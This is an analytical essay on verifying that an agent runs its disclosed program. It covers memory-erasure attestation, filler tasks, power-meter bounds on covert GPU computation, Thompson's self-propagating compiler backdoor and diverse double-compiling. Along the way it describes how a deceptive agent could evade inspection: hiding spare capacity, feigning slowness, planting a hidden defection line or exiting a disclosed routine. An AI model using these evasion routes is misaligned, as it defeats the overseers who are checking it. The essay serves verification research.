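The experiment measured speed and didn't test the protocols against a helper. On the CC2652, the 71 rounds of the network version took about 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each. In 93 milliseconds, a radio signal could reach a helper almost 14,000 km away and return, so an inspector with such a slow link couldn't rely on the speed of light to exclude a helper. The inspector would need faster radio equipment, or some reason to think the helper's own link was slow.

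Gil-Pons and colleagues conclude that the protocols are practical, although a slow device may need several minutes to erase its whole memory securely. In their runs, they erased only an array inside each chip's memory, because larger arrays might have overwritten data the chip was using. Overwriting the whole memory would require code written for each type of chip.

### What a device can do after it passes

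A device that passes the test has shown that its memory was full of the inspector's data when it answered. A hidden program may still exist on another machine. A backup isn't evidence of cheating, because the test erases everything in the device's memory and an honest agent would probably keep a copy of its data elsewhere too. If the agent runs on several machines, the one the inspector erased may not be the one that chooses its move.

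A device can also download a hidden program again as soon as the test ends. For a single move, the inspector can prevent this by installing the declared program and keeping the device isolated until it has moved. In a repeated game, the inspector has to keep the device isolated throughout or repeat the test before each move. Each test would take about a minute and a half on the MicaZ.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of how fast the device can compute. Speed doesn't matter if the device has to return a random string, but the seed-based protocols work only if the device can't recompute missing labels within the time limit. An inspector using one must know how many hashes the device can compute in that time, because a device with undeclared computing power could discard labels, keep a hidden program in their place, and still answer in time.

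## A machine that may have spare computing power

A device can fill its memory with an inspector's data and still have spare processing capacity, which it could use to run a second program beside the declared one. Logs can't rule this out, as PaulK noted on LessWrong, and neither can a cryptographic proof that the declared code ran. PaulK argued that the inspector also has to know something about the other party's computing resources.

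### What a proof of correct computation establishes

Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, survey methods by which one computer can prove to another that it did a calculation correctly. The inspector specifies a program f and an input x, and the agent returns an output y with a proof that y = f(x). The inspector accepts the proof if the equation is true, and almost always rejects any proof the agent offers if it is false. Checking the proof takes much less work than redoing the calculation.

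Checking a matrix multiplication can take far less computation than repeating it. Suppose the agent multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a table C. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes a billion steps. Instead, the inspector can pick a random column r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. That takes about three million steps. If C is correct, the two results always match. If C has an error anywhere, they differ for at least half of the possible columns. A wrong answer passes at most one time in 32 with five random columns, and about one time in a million with 20.

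For calculations in general, the agent writes its proof in a redundant form, so that an error anywhere shows up in many places and the inspector has to read only a few randomly chosen points. Error-correcting codes served the same purpose in the storage audit. Woodcock and colleagues thought in 2022 that the working systems could handle only fairly small calculations, mainly because producing the proof takes the agent so much computation.

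Such a proof establishes a fact about f, x and y, which holds whatever else the agent's machine was doing. The agent could supply a valid proof while running ten other programs, or even have another machine do the calculation.

For a single choice, this may not matter. Let f be the disclosed program and x everything it reads, including its stored data. The proof then shows that y is the move the disclosed program chooses. Suppose a referee carries out only moves that come with a valid proof. If a hidden line changes "cooperate" to "defect", the agent can't prove that the disclosed program chose to defect, so the referee won't carry out the defection. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know what else the machine ran. Without a referee, the agent can prove that the disclosed program chose to cooperate and then defect anyway.

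### Using up the surplus

If there is no referee, the inspector can try to leave the machine no capacity for undisclosed computation. PaulK suggested filling whatever capacity the agreed program leaves over with a task that is hard to do but easy to check, such as inverting a hash function. The agent might have to find a number whose hash falls below some threshold. If one number in 2²⁴ qualifies, the search takes nearly 17 million attempts on average, while the inspector can check the answer by computing one hash.

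Suppose the agent declares that its machine can do 100 units of work per second. The agreed program uses 60, so the inspector sets a filler task that uses the other 40. If the true capacity is 100 and a hidden program uses 20, only 20 are left for the filler. The filler answers then take twice as long as they should, and the inspector notices.

Now suppose the true capacity is 120 units. The agent runs the agreed program with 60 units and the filler with 40, and has 20 left for the hidden program. All its answers arrive on time, as they would from an honest agent with 100 units.

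The inspector can't solve this problem by making the filler larger. A filler of 60 would use up the extra capacity, but an honest agent with 100 units would fail the test. Completing a task shows that an agent has at least a certain capacity, but the inspector needs an upper limit, which no completed task can establish.

Filler tasks can reveal competing work on hardware of known speed. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested several on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. On one model of GPU, hash puzzles took longer to solve when a small language model was running on the same chip, and longer still with a larger one. The researchers describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of GPU use, not proof.

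Solving times for hash puzzles also vary by chance, because each attempt is a fresh guess. If an honest agent takes one second on average, about 14% of its answers will take more than two seconds. A hundred puzzles are plenty to distinguish the honest agent from one that averages two seconds. But if the hidden program takes 1 unit of computing power instead of 20, the average rises only to about 1.026 seconds. The inspector would need around 14,000 puzzles before the expected difference reached three standard errors.

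A task with a fixed number of steps takes a more predictable amount of time. Monfared and colleagues got much steadier times from repeated squaring, the same kind of calculation that made an earlier program slow to predict.

### Objections to filler tasks

Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion objected that the agent might know a faster method, or have hardware that the inspector hasn't thought of. If the agent can do the filler with 20 units of work instead of 40, it has 20 to spare even if it declared its capacity honestly. The general formula is:

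spare capacity = true capacity − actual cost of the agreed program − actual cost of the filler

To limit the spare capacity, the inspector needs an upper limit on the true capacity and lower limits on both amounts of computation, but nobody has proved that common hash functions take as much work to invert as people believe. The inspector can reduce the risk by choosing a task that the declared hardware is very good at. Monfared and colleagues include matrix multiplication for this reason, since many GPUs have special circuits for it that an ordinary processor can't match. They check the products with random columns, as in the example above. Choosing such a task makes it harder for the agent to gain by using another kind of machine, but the agent might still have a better algorithm.

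The same contributor pointed out that an agent could pretend to be slow. A machine with 120 units can behave in every test as if it had 100. PaulK agreed that this was a complication and suggested that the parties could require each other to use standard hardware. The inspector could then look up a machine's speed instead of measuring it, but would still have to make sure it knew about every machine.

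The agent may also have good reason to refuse, because a machine working at full capacity has no computing power left to respond to an attack. PaulK accepted this too, and could picture filler tasks being used only for short periods, perhaps during important negotiations, or between very unequal parties. PaulK compared the arrangement to a feudal lord keeping his vassals too busy to plot and protecting them in return.

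Between equals, the honest party bears most of the risk. Suppose two agents agree to fill each other's machines, and one has 20 undeclared units. That agent can still act freely while the other can't, so the test gives the cheat an advantage it would not otherwise have had.

### Timing an honest answer

A deceptive agent can work out what an honest agent would say and give the same answer. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the deceptive agent might take longer, since it also has to decide whether to give that answer. An inspector that knows the agent's computing power very precisely might detect the delay.

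The inspector has to know the machine's speed more precisely than the delay it hopes to detect. Suppose an honest answer takes 10 seconds and deception adds 1% to the work. The deceptive agent would take 10.1 seconds on the declared machine, but if the real machine is 1% faster, it takes 10 seconds and the inspector can't distinguish it from an honest agent. The extra work may be far less than 1%. The hidden line that changed FairBot's move took only a few instructions, after a search that could take billions.

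*provably honest a first step*, another LessWrong post, proposed a timing test of this sort as a proof of honesty. A commenter replied that the test looked more like a heuristic and that it was unclear how it would apply to neural networks. In a standard feedforward network, data pass once through a fixed series of layers, so the amount of computation is the same whatever the network's weights are. A network trained to deceive would answer as quickly as an honest one of the same size. The timing test relies on deception adding a step to an honest procedure, and a network doesn't need a separate step to deceive.

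Engineers have used timing for the more modest purpose of checking which software a small device is running. The inspector asks the device to compute a checksum of its own software and measures how long it takes. The checksum routine is written so that a device with altered software needs extra steps to produce the right answer, and so replies late. Two well-known schemes of this kind are SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005), both cited in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025).

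These methods depend on strong assumptions. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists three: the device gets no help from other devices, nobody can write a faster version of the routine, and the device can't divide the work among parallel processors. The inspector also has to be a single network hop away, because longer connections make the timing unreliable. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating software in small devices, concludes that such methods are unsuitable for checking devices remotely in realistic settings, such as over the Internet. Like a filler task, a timing test works only if the inspector already has a reliable upper limit on how fast the agent can compute.

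### Accounting for a machine's whole capacity

Researchers face the same problem when they consider how states could check each other's compliance with agreements to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that the declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The proofs that *State of the Art Report* covers could help verify declared uses, but ruling out undeclared uses requires evidence about the whole machine.

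*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called "compute accounting", in which an operator verifiably reports every job that its data centres ran and shows that the jobs add up to the data centres' total capacity. Idle time can count towards the total, so the operator doesn't have to fill it with useless work. But the inspector then needs a way to confirm that the chips were idle, and in this proposal a trusted processor does this.

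Accounting for all of a chip's computing power is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the job strictly needs. An operator might exploit the difference. According to Baker and colleagues, useful work in AI training commonly reaches only around 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum. An inspector that required operators to account for 100% would therefore reject honest ones.

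Suppose the inspector accepts 50 units of useful work as full use of a machine whose theoretical maximum is 100. An operator that can get 60 units from it has 10 unaccounted for. If the inspector raises the standard to 60, honest operators that manage only 50 will fail. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

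The inspector can sometimes avoid the calculation by restricting the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group with slow enough links to the rest can't take part in a larger training run, however efficiently it works. The restriction wouldn't stop a hidden program small enough to run within one group.

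### Why one power reading fits many workloads

A meter on the power supply gives the inspector evidence that doesn't pass through the agent's own hardware or software. Every operation uses some energy, so a limit on energy implies a limit on computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how tight that limit is. They start from a simple equation:

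power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead covers everything that draws power without computing, such as cooling and current that leaks through an idle chip. The meter shows only the total for overhead and computation. The inspector could work out how many operations ran if it knew the overhead and the energy per operation, but it knows neither exactly. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore give the same reading as many that each use little.

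The energy per operation depends on how many transistors switch and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues found that on an NVIDIA A100, a GPU for data centres, the format of the numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, since numbers with more digits need more circuitry. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88, and their location in memory by a factor of 1.04. They did not vary the voltage, but estimate that it could contribute a factor of about 1.5.

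The measured operations each used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One joule was therefore enough for about 51 billion of the operations that used the most energy, or 1.27 trillion of those that used the least. Measuring for longer removes the meter's random errors but doesn't narrow this range.

### What the power-meter bound measures

Kimpson and colleagues ask how much hidden computation a machine could have done without raising its total energy use above what an honest run might have used. They express this amount as a share of the operations the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the inspector can confirm by other means that the declared work ran in its declared format.

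Energy and capacity each limit how much hidden work the machine can do, and the bound is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit depends on how uncertain the inspector is about the overhead and the energy that the declared work uses, and on the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The capacity limit is the amount of work that fits into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

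Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes, and suppose that this work uses 16-bit numbers. On the A100, a 16-bit operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the uncertainty is 1.09. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. Spread over the A100's maximum of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, this comes to 0.13 picojoules per operation. A hidden operation costs at least 0.51 picojoules. The energy limit is then:

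(1.09h + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 2.14h + 0.26

The capacity limit is 2(1 − h). The factor of 2 is included because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

As h, the amount of declared work, rises, the energy limit rises because the work's energy use becomes more uncertain, and the capacity limit falls because the machine has less free time. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both are 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the whole machine could do in the declared format.

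This is an upper limit, since it puts every uncertain quantity at its worst value at once, which perhaps no real schedule could do. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared work on an A100 with and without extra work. They found a run whose energy use an inspector would have had to accept as honest, although it included hidden work worth 0.41 of the machine's declared capacity. The declared work in that run took 21.6% of capacity, and the formula gives 0.72 for that load. The largest amount of hidden work that could go undetected therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

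Even 1.16 may be too low for an agent that controls its own voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the chip's clock speed, which stayed within 3% of its middle value while they measured the energy used by declared work. An agent that can change the clock speed, and the voltage with it, might widen the range. The measurements also come from one GPU model and from an energy counter on the chip rather than an external meter.

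### What each added condition contributes

The bound is much lower if the inspector knows more than the power reading and the number format. Each row below also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Quantity it changes | Hidden work not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Energy per declared operation: 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| Inspector repeats the declared work | Uncertainty in that energy: 1.09 → 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
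| Hidden work is of a kind already measured | Least energy per hidden operation: 0.51 → 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Chip has been in use | Uncertainty in overhead: 41.2 → 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The inspector can measure how much energy the declared work uses by repeating it on its own hardware. The remaining 0.05 picojoules allow for differences between the two machines. Kimpson and colleagues chose this figure partly because four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but they didn't test other kinds of hardware. If the machines differed by 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

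Repeating the work also helps little unless the inspector knows the clock speed at which the agent ran it. Voltage depends on clock speed, and the bound stays near 1 if the clock speed is unknown. Kimpson and colleagues discuss three ways an inspector might learn or fix the clock speed, and say none is ready for use. So for now, an inspector probably can't get the bound below 1 by repeating the work.

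The largest reduction comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model processing text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy was enough for only a fifth as many operations. But they measured only two arrangements of that model, and they stress that other useful work might use less energy.

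The last condition excludes the low overhead of a chip that has not yet started work. Overhead still makes up about 70% of the final bound of 0.059. If the inspector could measure the overhead directly with a trusted instrument, the bound would fall to 0.030.

A power meter can also supply some of the information that a filler task lacks. Take the agent that declares 100 units and has 120. The agreed program and the filler together use the full 100 declared units, so the capacity limit would wrongly rule out hidden work, because it relies on the false declaration. The energy limit doesn't rely on declared capacity, provided the undeclared processors share the metered supply and use at least as much energy per operation as the declared ones. With only the number format confirmed, the energy limit at h = 1 is 2.39, or 239 units, so the inspector could miss the 20 hidden units. Under all four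 conditions, the limit is about 6 units, and the inspector would notice the hidden 20.

A chip's electrical activity can also indicate what kind of work it is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current during permitted work and then looked for departures from those recordings. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends heavily on the recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so an inspector would see that something was wrong. But if the operator corrupted the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training and raise no alarm.

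### How much computing power a hidden subroutine needs

Even the bound of 0.059 leaves room for about 18 trillion operations a second on an A100, and the hidden line added to FairBot needs only a few. No meter or filler task described here is precise enough to detect that line. An inspector worried about such a line would do better to use the referee.

Limits on spare capacity are more useful when the inspector fears a large hidden calculation, such as training a model or simulating the inspector. For example, the diagonal program has to run the inspector before it can choose a move. Suppose this takes 1,000 units of work and the agent has to move within 10 seconds. The agent then needs at least 100 spare units per second to finish in time, so the inspector only has to show that it has less than that, not that it has no spare capacity at all.

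The inspector must keep this limit in place from when the agent receives the inspector's program until the agent moves. If the filler task starts 50 seconds after the agent receives the program, an agent with only 20 spare units has already had time to finish the calculation.

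## A compiler that preserves its own alteration, and the check that needs a check

The hidden line added to FairBot uses almost no memory or computing power, so an inspector's best hope of finding it may be to read the program. People read source code, the text a programmer writes. A processor can't run that text directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into an executable, a file of numbers that stand for the processor's instructions. If someone has tampered with the compiler, an agent can disclose all its source code and still run an extra line that appears in no source code anywhere. The agent itself may not know about the line.

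Thompson (1984) showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how such an alteration can persist after every trace of it has been removed from the source code.

### How the alteration survives

Thompson begins with a harmless case. In C, the characters `\v` stand for a vertical tab, which computers represent by the number 11. The C compiler is written in C. A programmer who wants to add `\v` to the language has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source once, because the existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`. After compiling that source and installing the result, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is now in the executable but not in the source, and each new executable gets it from the one that compiled it.

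His alteration survives in the same way. Its target was `login`, the program that checks passwords on the operating system Unix:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translated `login`, the resulting program would also accept a password he knew.
2. He added further code so that, whenever the compiler translated its own source, it would insert both additions into the new compiler. (This needs the trick that gave the diagonal program its own text.)
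3. He compiled this source with a normal compiler and installed the result.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

Anyone who now reads the compiler's source finds nothing wrong with it, but recompiling it requires the installed executable, which puts both additions back into the new one.

The same compiler attack could target FairBot instead of `login`, adding a line that turns "cooperate" into "defect". The agent hands over the complete source of both FairBot and the compiler, and neither contains the alteration. The inspector finds its proof, cooperates, and gets 0. A shared computer like Tennenholtz's doesn't prevent this if the players submit source code, because that computer needs a compiler too.

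*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who described it in a 1974 study of the operating system Multics. Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs. He also altered the disassembler, the program that displays an executable as readable instructions, to hide the additions. As Wheeler recounts in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson made a mistake that caused the compiler to grow by one byte each time it was recompiled. The other group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was.

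To last, the alteration only has to recognise the next version of a compiler, which usually looks much like the previous one. In LWN's *Comments on "Pulling Linux up by its bootstraps"* (2024), one reader argues that the attack can't last because, by Rice's theorem, no program can recognise every C compiler from its source. The attack doesn't require this, but the reader is right that a completely rewritten compiler would probably escape. Wheeler calls this weakness "fragility" and notes that an attacker can reduce it by planting several alterations that each look for something different.

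### Where the chain of compilers ends

Let P₀ be the executable that the agent runs, P₁ the compiler that produced it, P₂ the compiler that produced P₁, and so on. The inspector can read the source of each. To conclude that P₀ matches its source, the inspector must know that P₁ translated that source correctly. That requires P₁ to match its own source, which depends on P₂. Reading more source code doesn't help, because in Thompson's example none of it contains the alteration.

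This is the regress of evidence, and it also extends to the levels below the compiler. Thompson says that he could have altered an assembler, a loader (which puts programs into memory) or the processor's microcode, and that alterations at lower levels are harder to detect. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Evron, 2009), a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's dissertation, describes the chain as continuing up and down until "you take something on blind faith".

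The regress can't be infinite. There have been finitely many compilers, and somebody must have written the first one without a compiler. A machine also has finitely many layers between the source code and the transistors. But a finite chain still ends in something unchecked. If no tool in a finite collection helps to check itself, directly or through others, you can go from any tool to one that checked it, then to one that checked that, without ever returning to a tool you have visited. Since the collection is finite, you must eventually reach a tool that nobody has checked.

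The three ways out of that argument are the three forms that epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) recognise for a chain of reasons. The chain can stop at a foundation that has no further support, loop back on itself, or go on forever.

Programmers have long tested a compiler by having it translate its own source, using the result to translate the same source again, and checking that the two output files are identical. This test catches many accidental errors, and it would have caught Thompson's extra byte. It can't catch a correctly written alteration, because the alteration copies itself exactly each time.

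A foundation that once existed may now be out of reach. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) gives the example of GCC, a widely used set of compilers. Since version 4.8, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which GCC itself provides. Someone who wants to start from nothing has to find a way to build an older version first.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, brings in a compiler from outside the suspect chain. Henry Spencer proposed it in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the conditions, proved that it works and tried it. Call the suspect executable A, its source S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's supplier says that it built A by compiling S with a compiler that was itself built from S. The inspector then does the following:

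1. Compile S with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

X and A will almost certainly be different files, because different compilers choose different instructions for the same source. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. Two good compilers will produce different executables from it, but both executables will print 4. S is also a program, and its output is an executable. X and an unaltered A are both translations of S, so they should produce identical files when each compiles S. X produces Y, and an unaltered A reproduces itself, so Y should be the same file as A.

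If A contains an alteration, Y won't contain it unless T or something else used in the test has put it there. A itself never runs during these steps, so its alteration has no chance to act. (If the supplier built A with a compiler whose source was different from S, such as an older version, the inspector compiles that other source in step 1.)

The method depends on several assumptions:

- T must translate the source correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that the source uses.
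- The compiler that the source describes must always produce the same file from the same input. If it stamps each file with the time, for instance, the inspector has to control or allow for that.
- The inspector must have the right copies of A and the source.
- T, the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that changes the result of this test.

The last condition allows T to be slow, or even malicious, provided that it does nothing malicious when it compiles this particular source. But the inspector must also consider the operating system, because if A compiled it, A's alteration could be running during the test.

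Under these assumptions, a match proves that A does what its source specifies. It doesn't show that the source is harmless, so the inspector still has to read it, with the difficulties that the Goldbach program illustrated. The inspector can then use A to compile the agent's source and install the result. A mismatch may mean that A contains an alteration, but it can also occur because the supplier built A with different settings or because one of the assumptions failed. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate alteration. Several attempts with GCC failed unexpectedly, and he and a colleague had to find out why before they got a match.

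The inspector uses T only as a check because T may be too slow or too limited for daily work, and using it for everything would make the inspector depend entirely on T. With T as a check, an attacker has to alter both compilers to escape detection. The inspector can also choose T after the attacker has finished, or write T and never publish it.

### Building everything from 357 bytes

Another approach is to make the foundation so small that a person can check it. Janneke reports that the operating system Guix can build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program called the hex0 seed. The program only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes each pair as one byte. For example, it turns the digits `58` into the byte for the x86 instruction that takes a value off the stack.

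The program's source is a list of pairs of hexadecimal digits with comments. According to the Guix manual, you get the executable by deleting the comments and turning each pair into a byte. The source and executable are therefore the same program in two notations, and a patient person with a processor manual can check all 714 digits.

The seed builds a slightly more capable version of itself, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, whose core is an interpreter of about 5,000 lines. Mes builds a small C compiler called TinyCC, which leads to a version of GCC old enough not to need C++, and then to newer versions. Somebody still has to read the source at every step, and the project *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* publishes lists of sources and processes to make that possible.

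Builds that start from the 357 bytes also rely on other software that nobody has built from source. In 2023 Guix needed a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, to run the first steps. It also needed a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Zakaria (2026) used a different build system to build a C++ compiler and its supporting tools from the 357 bytes, but still needed a ready-made shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

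The live-bootstrap project also removes the need for an existing kernel by starting with a tiny one written in the same hexadecimal notation. A developer says in a June entry in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that only live-bootstrap can start without a running Linux kernel, and only on 32-bit x86 processors. The page for *stage0-posix*, the collection of early steps that these projects share, describes the kernel problem as solved "up to the firmware level" and invites hardware developers to continue down to the transistors.

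Firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, is large and mostly secret on x86 computers, and one live-bootstrap author agrees in the LWN discussion that it is very hard to trust. A reader there says that people already trust GCC and Linux more than firmware and hardware, so securing the software further adds little real security. That seems right if an attacker controls the firmware, but it is less persuasive if the attacker can alter only a compiler, which is probably far more common. In 2015, for example, attackers got malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps, by one security firm's estimate, after developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools.

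### Several tools in place of one

The small seed is a foundation in the epistemologist's sense. People can inspect it by eye, but they then rely on the processor and on whatever displays the bytes. Diverse double-compiling also has a foundation, since nothing in the test checks the compiler T. An inspector can check T with a third compiler, and that one with a fourth. Even an inspector who hopes to continue the chain without end has to decide after finitely many checks.

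Still, comparing T's result with A requires a weaker assumption than trusting T alone. An inspector that relies on T alone needs T to be free of every harmful alteration, while one that makes the comparison needs only that T doesn't reproduce A's alteration. T could contain a different harmful alteration and still meet that condition. A live-bootstrap author makes the same point about building on many different machines: if all the results match, either nobody has subverted any of the machines, or somebody has subverted them all in the same way.

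How much weaker the assumption is depends on what the tools have in common. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Wheeler replies that two programmers can easily make the same mistake in a difficult passage, but are very unlikely to write the same self-copying alteration by accident. His reply is convincing about accidents, but it doesn't cover an attacker who alters both compilers or something that both of them use.

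An example with made-up numbers shows why shared parts matter. Suppose the inspector thinks A has a 1 in 10 chance of containing an alteration, and that if it does, each other compiler has a 1 in 20 chance of reproducing it. An unaltered A always matches.

| Evidence | Chance that A is altered |
|---|---|
| No test | 1 in 10 |
| One match | about 1 in 180 |
| Three matches, compilers independent | about 1 in 72,000 |
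| Three matches, with a 1% chance that a shared part reproduces the alteration in every test | about 1 in 890 |
| Any number of matches, with the same shared part | never below about 1 in 901 |

With a shared part, the inspector gains almost nothing after the third match and would do better to replace that part.

In real tests, the builds being compared have had much of their software in common. Developers built the Mes compiler on three systems, Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC, and got the same file each time. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because all three builds used GCC and many of the same underlying components. The developers later got the same file with TinyCC. According to a reader on LWN, developers showed in 2014 that SBCL, a Lisp compiler, came out identical whichever Lisp compiler had built it.

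*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) describes a build that starts from any of several existing shells instead of a single small seed. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself and TinyCC from readable source with any shell that follows the POSIX standard. Each shell is far too big to check by hand, but independent groups wrote several of them, so the inspector can run the build on each and compare the results.

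Processors are harder to compare than files, which are equal if their bytes are equal. Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a processor with an addition that could be as small as one logic gate and that a single employee at a chip factory could insert. He hopes that X-ray methods will eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plans. In the meantime, as one LWN reader suggests, inspectors can repeat a build on machines that differ in maker, firmware and age.

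Another reader there built a computer whose processor runs on a programmable chip, which the owner configures after buying it. The computer is slow, but it can run the software that produces its own processor's design. The factory that makes the chip doesn't know what each part will do, so it can't easily tell where to put an alteration.

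## An agent that shows one routine, and the proposal to build a successor jointly

Even an inspector with a trustworthy compiler needs a program it can understand, and many agents don't have one. In a 2012 online exchange about agents that read each other's code, one participant worried that an agent that rewrote itself as something very simple, to become readable, would lose abilities it needs elsewhere. The agent also wouldn't know how its next inspector reads programs, and a rewrite that suited one inspector might not suit another.

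Another participant replied that an agent only needs to make readable the part of itself that governs the actions it wants to coordinate. It can write a short cooperation routine such as FairBot, leave the rest of itself unchanged, and let the routine choose its moves for a while. When the routine is no longer needed, the agent goes back to deciding in its usual way. It can also end the routine early if the other agents stop cooperating or something unexpected happens.

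### A routine with an exit

The arrangement looks like this:

```
if the agent sees no reason to end the routine:
    let the cooperation routine choose the move
else:
    let the rest of the agent choose the move
```

The inspector receives the cooperation routine and can prove things about it. The disclosure is faithful if the agent runs the routine as shown, but it is far from exhaustive, because the agent has withheld almost everything else, including its reasons for ending the routine.

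Suppose the two play ten rounds, and the routine plays tit for tat. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 30. If the agent stops following the routine just before the last round and defects, it gets 32 and the inspector gets 27.

Some exits are harmless, such as "stop if the inspector defected in the previous round", which could be a line of the routine because both sides can see whether it applies. But "stop if something unexpected happens" depends on what the rest of the agent expected, which the inspector can't see.

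The inspector may not need to see the hidden part of the agent if defecting would reduce the agent's total payoff enough. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that there will be another, and suppose the inspector defects forever once the agent has defected. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ), while one that defects now can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. But this calculation would also hold if the agent had disclosed nothing, and it assumes that the hidden part of the agent cares about the payoffs in the table. The disclosed routine helps the players coordinate, but most of the inspector's assurance comes from the payoffs.

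The participant who had raised the worry accepted the idea but said he would be afraid to use it. Showing the routine to honest inspectors could also expose it to hostile ones, who could exploit any flaw they found. Other agents might already have created hidden sub-agents to search for such flaws.

### What governs the exit

The agent could also disclose its rule for ending the routine. The inspector would then have to ask what can change that rule, which leads to the same regress of levels as with the manager program.

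An agent might try to end the regress with a one-line clause such as "nothing may change this rule, including this clause". But the clause works only if nothing else in the machine can overwrite it, and the inspector can't know that without knowing what else is in the machine. Similarly, Germany's constitution forbids amendments to some of its principles, but this restrains only people who follow the constitution.

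Economists have described a similar regress inside a single agent. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers an agent that doesn't always find its best action because thinking takes effort. Models of such an agent commonly assumed that it chooses the best decision procedure, taking that effort into account. But if the best action is too hard to find, the best procedure may be too. The same problem arises if the agent is instead assumed to choose the best procedure for choosing a procedure.

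In Lipman's example, one action pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what the second action pays.

Suppose the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. Each action then looks worth $100. If the agent tested the number first, it would get $200 half the time and $100 otherwise, which averages $150, so the test is worth up to $50. Now suppose the test will cost either $10 or $110, with equal probability. The average cost is $60, which is more than the test is worth, so the agent shouldn't run it without knowing the cost. If it could learn the cost first, it would test only when the cost was $10, and would average $120 after paying for the test. Learning the cost is therefore worth up to $20. But the agent may not know how hard it is to learn the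 cost, either.

### When the levels close

Lipman arranges the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains the actions. Level 1 adds every procedure that makes some calculations about the actions before choosing one. The agent may be unsure about these procedures too, so level 2 adds procedures that also investigate that uncertainty, and so on. The hierarchy closes if the options include every way the agent can reduce its uncertainty, and the model represents the agent's uncertainty about each of them.

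Combining all the finite levels usually still leaves out some of the agent's options. Consider a procedure that makes a calculation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about level 1, then one about level 2, and never stops. It goes beyond every finite level, so the combined list omits it, yet an agent with access to all the levels could follow it. Even a two-step procedure can be missing from the list. If its first calculation has infinitely many possible results, its second can be about level n whenever the first gives the nth result.

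The finite levels are enough if three limits hold together:

- each calculation has finitely many possible results;
- each procedure has a finite limit on its number of steps;
- each calculation draws on fewer than some fixed finite number of levels.

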